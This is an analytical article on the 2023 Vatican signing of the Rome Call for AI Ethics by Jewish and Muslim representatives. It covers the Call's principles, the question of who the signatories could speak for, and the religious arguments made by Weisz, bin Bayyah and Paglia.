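# The 2023 signing of the Rome Call for AI Ethics by Jewish and Muslim representatives

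## The Rome Call and the three religious bodies before 2023

On 10 January 2023, representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, an Emirati body of Muslim scholars, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at the Vatican. The Rome Call is a voluntary statement of principles for artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican body for bioethics and the ethics of technology, launched it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government. The organisers presented the 2023 signing as a joint commitment of the three Abrahamic religions, Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

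### How the Rome Call came about

The Rome Call grew out of conversations between Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who led the Academy at the time, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Paglia writes in his book *Anima digitale*, as recounted in *Abrahamic religions in favor of human-centered technology* (Tridente, 2023), that Smith confided that he needed a kind of "soul supplement" in the company. Paglia added that engineers find solutions, but ethical questions come up at every stage of making a device. The account is Paglia's own, but it agrees with what he told journalists three days before the launch, when he said that people "directly concerned" with AI had invited the Academy to deal with it (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly*, 2020).

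The Academy had traditionally worked on abortion, euthanasia and stem cells, but its 2019 assembly had already taken up robotics, and its 2020 assembly was to discuss AI. Andrea Ciucci (2026), in *Il dialogo interreligioso alla prova dell'intelligenza artificiale*, writes that the text followed two years of work on technology, ethics and human life and drew on experts from several fields. Ciucci is the Academy's chancellor, so this too is an insider's account.

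The first five people signed in Rome on 28 February 2020: Paglia, Smith, IBM's executive vice president John Kelly III, the FAO's director-general Qu Dongyu, and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for innovation. Paglia read out Pope Francis's prepared address on his behalf. Fortune (2020) pointed out the same day that Google, Amazon and Facebook were absent, though all three had put AI at the core of their business plans.

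Paglia told the journalists that the Rome Call was "not an official text of the Academy" but a set of shared commitments that the Academy proposed. Tridente reports that the Academy nevertheless submitted it for approval to the Secretariat of State, the central office of the Vatican's government. The promoters deliberately kept the Call's website separate from the Vatican's. Ciucci considers this decisive for what came later, because it let the Academy ask leaders of other religions to join an open text rather than sign a Catholic one.

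### What the text contains

The wording of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) supports Ciucci's account. The document is a few pages long and does not mention God, scripture or the Church. It cites only the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the word "religion" occurs once, in a list of grounds on which algorithms must not discriminate. The closest it comes to religious language is "common and shared home", a phrase for the planet that recalls Francis's language. In his 2020 address, which Ciucci quotes, Francis gave a reason for relying on human rights, saying that they are an important point of convergence where different views of the world meet.

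The Rome Call has an introduction and three sections, on ethics, education and rights. The ethics section starts from the equal dignity of all human beings and derives three requirements for technical progress: it must exclude nobody, aim at the good of humankind and of each person, and care for the planet. The section also says that people must know when they are dealing with a machine, and that nobody may use AI to exploit others, especially the vulnerable.

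In the section on education, the signatories ask for school curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology. They also want lifelong learning for the elderly, with offline services during the digital transition, and they want AI to support people with disabilities, for instance through remote work.

The Rome Call comes closest to law in its section on rights, which suggests a "duty of explanation". AI systems would have to give individuals information about the logic behind their decisions, and their makers would have to make the systems' criteria and purpose understandable. The section also calls for new regulation of technologies that carry a higher risk for human rights, with facial recognition as the only named example. It makes these proposals cautiously, calling it essential "to consider some form of" this duty and legal regulation indispensable "in some cases".

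The text ends with six principles, given without examples. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and member of the Academy, has raised the cases of loans, job applications and medical diagnoses in speeches about AI. These cases make it easier to see what each principle would require of a company or public office.

| Principle | Meaning | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must, in principle, be explainable | A bank tells a refused applicant which facts led its program to turn down the loan |
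| Inclusion | AI must take everyone's needs into account, so that all can benefit | A city that moves its services online keeps a counter open for elderly residents |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | A hospital names the doctor who answers for a diagnosis that software suggested |
| Impartiality | Nobody may create bias or act on it | A program that ranks job applicants marks nobody down for ethnicity, gender or age |
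| Reliability | AI systems must be able to work reliably | A diagnostic program does as well on new patients as it did in its tests |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | A clinic guards the patient records in its system against theft and does not sell them |

The RenAIssance Foundation's *The call*, a shorter version on the Call's website, is stricter than the signed text in two places. It requires that AI systems be "understandable to all" and that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. The signed text requires only that systems be explainable "in principle" and that designers and deployers "proceed with responsibility and transparency". Benanti told journalists in 2020 that the most efficient algorithms are the ones people understand least, so a strict rule on transparency would have ruled out some of the best-performing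 systems of the day.

The text also names nobody to check whether signatories keep to it. Outside the text, the RenAIssance Foundation says that organisations endorsing the Call must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them to partners and report on what they have done. Fortune predicted on the day of the launch that critics would make the usual complaint about AI ethics charters, that they are vague, impractical and lacking in enforcement. Judged on the wording alone, the complaint is fair, since a principle such as "AI systems must be able to work reliably" gives an engineer no threshold to meet.

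### Algorethics

The Rome Call names its approach "algor-ethics", which it defines as the ethical use of AI according to the six principles. Benanti uses the word in a more specific sense.

He argued at the 2020 press conference that a human being knows a choice as good or evil, while a machine chooses using numerical values in data. If machines are to support people without replacing them, he said, someone has to find a way to express ethical values in the numbers that feed the algorithm. Algorethics, in this sense, is the work of making judgements of good and bad computable.

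Benanti used lending as an example. He said AI can predict who will repay a loan much better than a bank manager can, then asked on what basis people should let a machine decide who deserves trust. If a bank wants its program to treat two groups of applicants impartially, the programmer needs a numerical target. This could be an equal share of approvals in each group, or an equal chance of approval for the applicants in each group who would repay. A program tuned to meet one target will often miss the other, and collecting more data won't determine which target is fair.

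Benanti's idea also leaves that choice to people. In his speech at the 2023 event, which the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI Ethics* (2023) records, he again asked for a language that could translate moral values into something a machine can compute. But he said that "the true expert and bearer of values is man" and that human dignity requires protecting people in their dealings with machines. People therefore decide what matters, and the machine gets a numerical version of their decision.

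The Rome Call contains no such translation. It states six moral principles in ordinary language, which engineers would have to translate. Benanti has not always distinguished the two senses of "algorethics" either. In *Algorethics*, a speech in Bali in November 2022, he applied the word to the approach built on the six principles (Benanti, 2022).

### The three organising bodies

The Academy belongs to the Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church. John Paul II founded it in February 1994, according to an Omnes article on its statutes. It carries out its work on the Rome Call through the RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit that Francis established on 12 April 2021 at Paglia's proposal. The Foundation has its seat at the Academy, inside Vatican City State. It raises money and looks for partners among universities, companies, governments and international bodies to spread the Call. Paglia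 was its president, Benanti was its scientific director, and Ciucci coordinated its secretariat. The 2023 signing was the Foundation's first major event.

The Chief Rabbinate of Israel is an organ of the Israeli state. Lichtschein, in *A Cheat Sheet on the Israeli Chief Rabbinate*, describes it as the country's supreme authority on Jewish law, an Orthodox body whose legal and administrative powers extend to many secular matters. Two chief rabbis head it, one from each of the two main traditions of Jewish practice, Ashkenazi and Sephardi. Under the *Chief Rabbinate of Israel Law, 5740-1980*, its Council gives opinions on religious law to people who ask for them. The Rabbinate's commission for interreligious relations co-organised the 2023 event.

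The Chief Rabbinate of Israel also met regularly with the Vatican through a bilateral commission, which had held sixteen meetings before Covid interrupted them. According to the commission's joint statement, *17th Bilateral Commission Meeting* (2023), the delegations had not met for five years when they gathered again in May 2023. The Jewish and Muslim representatives therefore signed the Rome Call while these meetings were still suspended.

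The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace is the youngest of the three bodies and has the loosest legal tie to a state, though that tie is not weak. Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, an Islamic scholar, founded it in 2014 as the Forum for Promoting Peace in Muslim Societies, to unite scholars against extremism, sectarianism and terrorism. The foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates was its patron from the start. More than 250 scholars, academics and other public figures came to the opening, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Forum for Promoting Peace in Muslim Societies opens in Abu Dhabi* (2014). The organisers of the 2023 event put the figure at over 1,000, but the ministry's figure is safer because it dates from the opening.

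The Forum was still linked to the government when it met in Dubai in December 2021. The foreign minister was again its patron and the minister of tolerance opened the proceedings, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sheikh Nahyan bin Mubarak opens 8th Forum for Promoting Peace* (2021). By then Bin Bayyah also chaired the Emirates Fatwa Council, which issues religious rulings in the country.

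### The 2019 paper on the end of life

The Academy had brought Jews, Christians and Muslims together to sign a joint text once before. On 28 October 2019, at the Casina Pio IV, a villa in the Vatican gardens, they signed a paper against euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide, a subject much closer to the Academy's traditional work than AI.

The proposal came from the Jewish side. Avraham Steinberg, a rabbi and paediatric neurologist, had co-chaired Israel's National Council on Bioethics, and Francis had made him a member of the Academy in 2017. According to the Embassy of Israel's *End of Life*, Steinberg took a declaration on the subject to the pope after the bilateral commission's meeting of November 2018. Gomes (2019) writes in *Abrahamic religions* that Francis passed the idea to the Academy and that Paglia assembled an interfaith group to write the text. Gomes counts 30 signatories,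 while the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican's department for social questions, counted 40. The signatories included cardinals, representatives of the Orthodox patriarchates of Constantinople and Moscow, rabbis acting for the Chief Rabbinate, and Syamsul Anwar of Muhammadiyah, Indonesia's second-largest Islamic organisation.

The Holy See Press Office's *Position Paper of the Abrahamic Monotheistic Religions* (2019) holds that the law should forbid euthanasia and assisted suicide "with no exceptions", and that nobody should force health workers to take part. It accepts that doctors may withhold treatment that would only prolong suffering when death is imminent, and it supports palliative care for everyone. David Lau, Israel's Ashkenazi chief rabbi, made the same distinction in a letter of support, writing that in certain cases one may discuss not prolonging a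 life, but nobody may act to shorten it (quoted in JTA's *Israel's Chief Rabbinate signs interfaith document at Vatican denouncing euthanasia*).

As in 2019, Paglia's Academy was behind the 2023 event, the venue was the Casina Pio IV, the Chief Rabbinate took part, and the pope received the participants on the same day. Eliezer Simha Weisz, who signed the Rome Call for the Rabbinate, may also have been in the 2019 delegation, since the embassy lists a Rabbi "Weis" among its members. The 2019 paper closes with a commitment to involve "the other religions and all people of goodwill", and in January 2023 Francis praised his visitors for wanting to do the same with AI.

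An interfaith group wrote the 2019 paper at a rabbi's request. The paper argues from religious belief, calling life a divine gift and distinguishing its values from "secular humanistic" ones. The Rome Call was already three years old when the Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it. Its first signatories included technology companies, and it was written in terms of human rights. Signing it also committed them to less, because few people would argue for unreliable or biased AI, whereas a government could adopt or reject the 2019 paper's call for a ban without exceptions.

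Ciucci attributes the idea of bringing other religions into the Rome Call to several people, whom he does not name. The effort had begun by the Call's first anniversary in 2021, when Paglia announced in the Pontifical Academy for Life's anniversary statement, *Building momentum on the ethical approach towards Artificial Intelligence*, that "a channel of dialogue with monotheistic religions is open". In Bali in November 2022, two months before the signing, Benanti told religious leaders that the dialogue was continuing and asked them to endorse the Call as well.

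## The signing on 10 January 2023: who signed and what it committed them to

### The morning at the Casina Pio IV

Paglia opened the event by calling it a joint appeal "in the name of brotherhood and peace – even in the field of technology". Rabbi Weisz spoke next, followed by Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, the Forum's secretary general. The guests also watched a video message from the Forum's president, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah. Benanti lectured on algorethics, the religious leaders signed the Rome Call, and the group then went to the Apostolic Palace to meet Pope Francis.

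This order comes from the RenAIssance Foundation's press release of the same day. Later accounts differ slightly. The foundation's *Mission Report* (2024) places Benanti's lecture in the closing session, after the audience, and Tridente seems to put the audience before the signing. The press release is safer to rely on because it was issued that day and agrees with the Holy See Press Office's advance programme on the timing of Benanti's lecture.

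### Who signed, and with what authority

Al Mahfoudh signed alongside Paglia and Weisz. The advance programme had named his father, Abdallah bin Bayyah, instead, but Abdallah spoke only in a prerecorded video, according to Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023). The *Mission Report* describes Al Mahfoudh as representing his father.

The confusion lasted because Francis greeted "Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah" in the published text of his address. Whoever drafted the greeting probably worked from the advance programme. Tridente's article also says that Francis received the father, but the photograph above it shows Francis greeting "Sheikh Al-Mahfoudh bin Abdallah".

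Paglia signed too, but he had already done so in 2020. The new signatories were therefore two men, Weisz and Al Mahfoudh.

Weisz, whom the organisers called "Chief Rabbi", was a member of the Chief Rabbinate's Council, not one of its two heads. Rabbis of Israeli towns also carry the title. JNS's *Heads of three Abrahamic faiths sign historic document against 'mercy killing'* calls Ratzon Arousi, another Council member, chief rabbi of Kiryat Ono. Arousi was also president of the Rabbinate's commission for dialogue with the Holy See when he joined an appeal over Ukraine in March 2022, according to Exaudi's *Religious Leaders Appeal to Patiarch Kirill of Moscow*. The Rabbinate therefore sent neither of its two heads to sign, and apparently not the president of that commission either.

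No decision by the Chief Rabbinate's Council or by the Forum to adopt the Rome Call is publicly known. Some later signatories did leave such a record. When a working group of the Canadian Council of Churches joined in October 2024, it announced that its members' denominations had endorsed the move and that the Council's governing board had approved it. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed "on behalf of the Church of England" in April 2024, according to Anglican Ink's *Archbishop Welby signs 'Rome Call for AI Ethics'* (2024).

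Both men nevertheless had institutional backing. The Rabbinate's commission for interreligious relations co-organised the event, and Weisz still presented his speech as the Rabbinate's contribution three years later, in The Times of Israel's *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (2026). He had some kind of mandate from the Rabbinate, but how far it went is unclear. The Forum's backing is easier to establish, since its founder and president recorded a message for the occasion and sent his secretary general to sign.

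### The Pope's address

Francis received the group in the Clementine Hall. In his *Address to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (Francis, 2023), he said that the Jewish and Muslim delegations were looking at AI from a perspective inspired by *Fratelli Tutti*, his 2020 encyclical on human fraternity, though they had religious reasons of their own. He also called fraternity among all people "the precondition" for technology to serve justice and peace. In his account, cooperation between the religions would help make good technology possible.

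Francis warned against discriminatory uses of AI that harm the weakest. His one concrete example was asylum, where he said that nobody should let an algorithm decide an asylum seeker's fate. Authorities were already using such tools. Glatz (2023), in *Artificial intelligence must not hurt the most vulnerable, pope says*, mentions iris and fingerprint recognition, and software that collects online data to screen or track people. Tridente points to Germany's migration office, whose methods the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had criticised. In April 2023 the RenAIssance Foundation's study centre produced a paper on AI in migration management.

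Here Francis asked for more than the Rome Call does, since the Call does not reserve any decision for a human being. Suppose a migration office lets a program decide asylum claims. The office tells each applicant which facts counted, checks that the program treats nationalities alike, and names an official who answers for the results. It could reasonably say it meets the Call's principles of transparency, impartiality and responsibility. Francis would still object, because a program would be making the decision.

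He described the Call as "a useful tool for a common dialogue among all". He repeated his 2020 point about human rights as common ground and welcomed the growing number of signatories. He also encouraged his visitors to involve the other great religions, so that algorethics would shape technical solutions as well as public debate. He did not ask the signatories to account for what they had done so far.

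### The companies and the afternoon speakers

After the audience, three of the Call's first partners renewed their support. Brad Smith, who spoke for Microsoft, had signed in person in 2020. Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, and Maximo Torero Cullen, the FAO's chief economist, spoke for organisations that other people had signed for. The Italian government was also a first signatory, but the organisers list no Italian minister among the day's speakers.

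Six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Smith correctly predicted that AI would "burst into public use" in 2023, as the internet browser had in 1995 and the iPhone in 2007. He said the technology was "too important to be left to the technologists alone" and called a phrase from the Pope's address, about technology at the service of the common good, a "North Star".

Gil was more cautious, saying there was no "grand solution", only "a cocktail of answers". He said the same kind of software that finds tumours in a scan can also be used for facial recognition with bad aims. He reaffirmed IBM's commitment to the Call. Torero Cullen said the FAO was honoured to be among the first signatories and congratulated the new ones.

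In the statements that the organisers and Catholic News Service published, none of the three announced a date, a sum of money or a change to a product. They also didn't tell the new signatories what they had changed since 2020.

Five speakers then gave lectures on the ethics of technology from religious and secular viewpoints:

- Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain
- Mario Rasetti, a theoretical physicist from Turin
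- Hamza Yusuf, president of Zaytuna College, a Muslim college in California
- Aviad Hacohen, an Israeli law professor
- Sebastiano Maffettone, a professor at LUISS University in Rome

Rabbi David Rosen, international director of interreligious affairs at the American Jewish Committee, spoke in an interfaith session and differed from most of the other speakers. He said that religion had its own history of abuse and that technology could help hold religion to account. Jewish News' *Senior rabbi tells Vatican* reports that he wanted the two sides to become partners and called the suggestion potentially "heretical".

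The event ended with a reading of the organisers' joint declaration, a separate text from the Call. Paglia announced that leaders of Eastern religions would sign the Call in Japan in July 2023. They did so in July 2024.

### Whether the Call binds anyone

The organisers wrote in the notes to their press release that the Call "binds its signatories to comply with its principles", and the RenAIssance Foundation writes on the Call's website that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" them. The signed text is weaker, since in the paragraph that introduces the six principles the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life included no clause on breaches, disputes or withdrawal and named no court or arbitrator. Nothing in the text gives one signatory a legal claim against another.

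The conditions for joining are the closest thing to a set of duties. Besides the duties to apply the principles, promote them and report, the RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* asks for organisations that "have not implemented policies or undertaken actions" incompatible with the Call. This would be a real restriction if someone checked it, but the Foundation mentions neither audits nor expulsion. It also gives no deadline for the reports and no standard for judging them. It offers signatories membership of a network and a place on its website. Its *Mission Report* for October 2022 to October 2023 covers conferences, new signatures and research, but does not review whether any signatory had kept its promises.

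This was normal for the field. AlgorithmWatch had collected more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines by April 2020, and Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, found that only a fraction had the enforcement mechanisms they needed. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) contains the harsher judgement that signing a code without clear and enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing".

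*The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (RenAIssance Foundation, 2022), however, quotes Paglia as saying at the launch that joining involved a commitment that would affect companies' costs. He was right about companies that act on the principles, since testing a system for bias and documenting how it works cost money. But the Call imposes no penalty on a company that signs and spends nothing, though its reputation may suffer.

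The promoters have also described their aim in terms that fit the text better than "binds". Paglia said in 2020 that the intention was "to create a movement". Benanti told Tews (2025, *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*) that the Call was "like a cultural movement" and would have succeeded when nobody needed it any more. He also said it was meant from the start to be "minimally acceptable to everyone", which helps explain why it has no sanctions. The organisers themselves called voluntary regulation "insufficient" in their joint declaration that afternoon.

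A religious body can break even fewer of the Call's promises than a company can, because most of the six principles concern people who design or deploy AI, and neither the Rabbinate nor the Forum builds any. The principles would apply if either body used AI. For example, if the Rabbinate used software to sort the applications it receives, it would owe applicants the same explanation and impartial treatment as any other public authority. Otherwise, a religious signatory can mainly promise to teach, persuade and recruit others.

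Later religious signatories have written such promises down. The Canadian group promised to educate its member churches and to spend six to twelve months encouraging a partner at the World Council of Churches to consider signing. The Oxford Interfaith Forum (2024) pledged to share teaching materials and good practice. An outsider can check at least some of these commitments. The organisers published no comparable list for the Rabbinate or the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace in January 2023.

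The signatures on the Rome Call placed no religious duty on any Jew or Muslim, because they were not rulings under religious law. A ruling by the Rabbinate's Council or by the Emirates Fatwa Council, which Abdallah bin Bayyah chaired, would have been stronger because it would have given believers instructions on, for example, the use of AI in medical decisions.

### How far the signatories could speak for Jews and Muslims

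The organisers gave two main reasons for an interreligious signing. They argued that such an event is valuable for the impact of its message, since three religions speaking together can offer guidance while technology is changing society. They also saw dialogue between religions as a way to build peace, in technology as in the rest of life. Paglia expected the signing to raise awareness of AI ethics in education, health, social equality and law. These aims require only that people notice the signatories and that their institutions have some influence, not that the signatories represent every believer.

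In 2024, after the signing in Japan, the organisers made a much larger claim. They cited the Pew Research Center's figure that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition, added that leaders of all major religions had now signed, and concluded in the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) that the Call's platform was "representative of most people on the planet". That doesn't follow, because most people who identify with a religion have never given the signatories authority to speak for them.

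Neither Judaism nor Islam has a single authority comparable to the papacy. The Chief Rabbinate is Orthodox, and nobody signed in January 2023 for the Reform or Conservative movements, to which many American Jews belong. Al Mahfoudh signed for an Emirati forum led by a Sunni scholar, and no Shia body took part. One Shia organisation, the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, joined in January 2026. The only Christian signatory was a Catholic archbishop. The 2019 paper on the end of life had a broader range of signatories, and it disproves Benanti's statement to Tews that the Rome Call was the first document on which the three Abrahamic religions had agreed.

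These gaps may matter little for principles as uncontroversial as the Call's, but some Orthodox Jews rejected the technology itself. In spring 2023, more than a dozen rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community banned ChatGPT and similar tools, according to Israel365 News' *Hasidic rabbis rule* (2023). That summer, 25 rabbis, including prominent heads of religious academies, called for a ban on AI chatbots, according to Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it's forbidden to use AI* (2023). They were responding to chatbots and not to the Rome Call, but their position is hard to reconcile with it because the Call treats AI as worth developing well, while these rabbis wanted their communities to avoid chatbots entirely.

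## The religious arguments and the joint declaration

The Rome Call bases its argument on human rights, so the religious leaders who gathered on 10 January 2023 gave their own reasons for supporting it. Weisz and Abdallah bin Bayyah both approved of invention, then set limits on it. Paglia spoke mainly about peace between communities.

### Weisz: human worth doesn't depend on intelligence

Weisz said that human inventions, including AI, show that God made people in his image. He said Jews should therefore respond to such work with a blessing that praises God for sharing his glory with "flesh and blood". But in the passages that the RenAIssance Foundation published, he added that creativity needs moral guidance from the Creator, and that without it human uniqueness and even humanity's existence could be in danger.

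Weisz then said that intelligence "doesn't make the human being", according to Catholic News Service. He said that human dignity comes from a "divine spark" and from being made in God's image. On this view, a machine that outperforms people has no claim to rank above them, and a person with severe dementia ranks no lower than a healthy one. He concluded that people must always keep precautions and controls in place so that AI never puts human life or autonomy at risk.

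Weisz used the example of the golem, a clay giant in Jewish folklore that comes to life through a mystical text. In one account, a golem made to defend a community escaped and "ran amok". Weisz said every golem story ends with people having to destroy or dismantle the creature, and he took from this a duty to ensure that inventions never cause harm.

His written presentation set a lower standard. Every invention has dangers, he wrote, and people accept them if safeguards prevent "consequential harm". Under the stricter standard, a hospital could not use a diagnostic program that missed a single tumour, even if its doctors missed more. Under the lower one, it could use the program as long as a doctor checked the results. Only the lower standard is workable, though it leaves open how much harm counts as consequential.

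In his 2026 article for The Times of Israel, Weisz cited the golem of the Maharal, a 16th-century rabbi of Prague, as a historical precedent for the AI debate. He also linked the golem to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". The precedent is weaker than he suggests, since The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* traces the familiar version of the story to a literary forgery of 1909. Its author, Rabbi Yudl Rosenberg, falsely claimed to have used a 300-year-old manuscript.

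Other golem stories suit his argument better. Public Discourse recounts that Rabbi Elijah of Chełm, in Poland, made a golem that obeyed him but grew until he judged that it would soon be able to destroy the world. In a story about fourteen centuries older, the golem of the sage Rava could not speak. Public Discourse takes this to mean that the golem could not answer for its actions and so had no moral standing. This is close to Weisz's distinction between ability and worth.

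Two other Jewish speakers used the story of the Tower of Babel, according to Sankibayeva (2023) in the magazine The Fountain. Hacohen said that nobody at the top of the tower could see the needy people on the ground. Rosen added that the builders wept when a brick fell and broke, but not when a worker fell and died. The story illustrates a different danger from the golem's, which is that a technology can do exactly what its makers want and still harm people they ignore.

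### Bin Bayyah: the search for knowledge and the rule against harm

Bin Bayyah also began with approval, saying that religions seek human happiness in this world and the next, and so encourage people to look for the means to it. He quoted a Quranic prayer for more knowledge and took it to cover worldly as well as religious learning. The Faraday Institute's *AI, Ethics & Faith* (2024), a handbook from a Cambridge centre for science and religion, quotes him at greater length, in words that often match the Vatican speech. In the handbook, he adds that religious civilisations produced discoveries when they flourished, and that religion encouraged them to do so.

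Bin Bayyah derived limits on AI from the purposes of Islamic law. Muslims speak of five "protected universals": religion, life, reason, property and human integrity, which includes the family and individual dignity. He thought AI could threaten life as an uncontrolled weapon, integrity through the loss of privacy, and property through electronic theft. He also feared that false information would divide societies and influence voters.

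To address these dangers, Bin Bayyah cited a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that there should be no harm and no returning of harm. He concluded that nobody may pursue wealth in the name of development if doing so harms others, and that nobody may interfere with researchers as long as their work harms no one. Under this rule, a company that knew its chatbot encouraged some teenagers to hurt themselves could not defend it by saying that it paid for further research. The rule would also protect a laboratory whose work merely offended people. Bin Bayyah added that laws and regulators "must set standards" to prevent harm.

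He wanted these rules to apply to non-Muslims too. In the Faraday Institute handbook, he says that an ethical system for AI should rest on innate values, "upon which no two people differ", and that God grants the resulting rights to "the believer and the atheist". He took the second phrase from the Charter of the New Alliance of Virtue, a 2019 document that the Forum had promoted.

The claim about innate values is too strong, because people may all agree that harm is bad and still disagree about what to do. Suppose the police want a program to scan private messages for terrorist plots. Scanning may save lives, but it invades everyone's privacy, and both life and dignity are on bin Bayyah's list. The rule against harm can't settle the matter alone, because either choice may harm someone.

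Sankibayeva reports that Hamza Yusuf cited a principle of Islamic law that offers some help with such cases, requiring people to "look down the road at the consequences". He retold a scene from Plato's *Phaedrus* in which the god Thoth presents writing as an aid to memory and a king replies that it will make people forgetful. The scene also shows how hard the principle is to apply, since the king foresaw one drawback of writing but missed most of its benefits.

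### Paglia: common technology and common brotherhood

Paglia said less about AI itself and presented the joint signing as an answer to an "increasingly urgent need" for peace, mutual respect and dialogue. In their notes to the RenAIssance Foundation press release, the organisers argued that Covid had shown that technology, and AI in particular, was everywhere. They said tools such as social media could promote brotherhood or spread division and mistrust, so all people of goodwill should discuss and agree on algorethics.

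The stronger part of this argument is that no single community can set the rules for a technology that everyone uses. Brotherhood may not have to come first, because states that distrust each other have long agreed on technical rules, such as how to share radio frequencies. Brotherhood matters more for how people use a technology once they have it, since a platform can remove some hateful posts but can't stop its users from wanting to write them.

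### What the joint declaration asked for

The declaration came from the religious side alone. The RenAIssance Foundation's *The Abrahamic commitment to the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2023) attributes it to representatives of the three promoting organisations, although Catholic News Service writes that the experts and academics present also agreed to it. Some readers have confused the declaration with the Rome Call. Sankibayeva, for example, lists the Call's six principles as the declaration's content.

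Catholic News Service reports two priorities in the declaration: "Do no harm", especially to the most vulnerable, and "Leave no one behind". The first resembles bin Bayyah's rule and Weisz's duty. The second was already a United Nations slogan, and IBM's Darío Gil also spoke that day of AI that leaves nobody behind. The declaration also demands international regulation.

| Subject | Rome Call (2020) | Joint declaration (2023) | Which asks for more |
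|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | New forms of regulation should promote transparency and compliance with ethical principles, especially for technologies that carry a higher risk for human rights | Voluntary regulation is insufficient, and international regulation must promote transparency and compliance with clear ethical principles | The declaration, because it asks for international rules and calls voluntary ones insufficient |
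| Harm | Nobody may use AI to exploit others, especially the vulnerable | "Do no harm", especially to the most vulnerable | The declaration, because it also covers harm that nobody intended |
| Access | AI must take everyone's needs into account, so that all can benefit | Everyone should have equal access to the benefits | The declaration, because people can all benefit without benefiting equally |
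| Transparency | AI systems must be explainable, and individuals should learn the logic behind decisions about them | International regulation must promote transparency | The Call, because it specifies what people should be able to learn |

The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) reported at the launch that the Rome Call included a request for regulation. The joint declaration added a demand for international rules and the judgement that voluntary regulation is "insufficient for the pace and scale of technological progress". The Rome Call is itself voluntary, so the religious bodies were admitting that the text they had just signed would not be enough. Signing it was still consistent with their demand, since people can adopt voluntary principles while they wait for a law. But Catholic News Service mentions no treaty, institution or deadline that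 would turn the demand into law.

Microsoft and IBM did not join in issuing the declaration, so they could renew their support for the Rome Call that day without endorsing international rules that would bind them. IBM, at least, did not oppose all regulation. Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) noted that the company had called for "targeted regulation".

### Whether agreement between religions adds reasons

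The declaration also claims that Catholics, Muslims and Jews share the same fundamental ethical values. Their agreement can be evidence for those values only if they reached it independently. But Weisz's main premise, that God made people in his image, comes from Genesis, which Christians also read as scripture. The Jewish and Muslim signatories also endorsed principles that the Academy and its partners had already written.

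The principles are general enough that people can reach them without religion. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a list that the Faraday Institute summarises in five points: inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, security and safety, and accountability. The principles in the Rome Call, issued a year later, are much the same.

A more distinctive religious proposal would have been harder to agree on. At a conference in the British parliament in June 2023, Rabbi Harris Bor suggested that the Sabbath could teach people to keep a time or space "where AI doesn't go". If the Rome Call had required companies to switch off their recommendation systems one day a week, it would have added something the OECD lacked, but few companies would have signed. Ciucci understood this trade-off. He told Religion News Service that if the religions discussed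 theology, "we will never get out of it alive", but that they could all sit at a table to do something for humanity (*In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*, 2024).

This leaves the interfaith argument with a dilemma. If the values are innate, as bin Bayyah holds, people can recognise them without religious leaders, but if they depend on revelation, an unbeliever has no reason to accept them. Many religious thinkers take the first option. Sohrab Ahmari, editor of the magazine Compact, praised Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI for reviving the idea of a universal human good that is "accessible through reason", according to Religion Watch's *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026). Someone who thinks this way would expect the religions to agree and would not see the Rome Call's secular wording as a defect.

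The religions can still give their own members further reasons to follow the principles. A Muslim engineer who cares little about a company charter may care a great deal about a saying of the Prophet, and Weisz's argument may similarly persuade a Jewish engineer. The Faraday Institute handbook goes further, arguing that religions have long experience with questions about what it means to be human and may value community more than the technology sector does. That may be true, but it fits poorly with the declaration's emphasis on common values. If the religions have something distinctive to teach, it should appear somewhere in the principles.

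Their reach is easier to show. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, said of a later Vatican meeting that he might reach a million people while the pope could reach two billion, according to Religion Watch's *On/File*. He also doubted that anyone else could have brought such a varied group together.

The declaration's use of population figures is weaker. About 80% of the world's people identify with a religion, and the organisers took this to show the "vital contribution of religious leaders to a well-functioning polity and good governance". But the figure measures only how people describe themselves, not whether they follow their leaders on technology or whether countries with influential clergy have better governments. It does support the more modest conclusion that anyone who makes rules for AI without considering religious people overlooks most of its possible users. Sajid Javid,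 a former British minister, made this argument at the June 2023 conference, using a similar figure of 85%. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) reported that leaders at an AI summit in Rome in October 2025 urged the world's 6 billion believers to mobilise and put pressure on AI laboratories.

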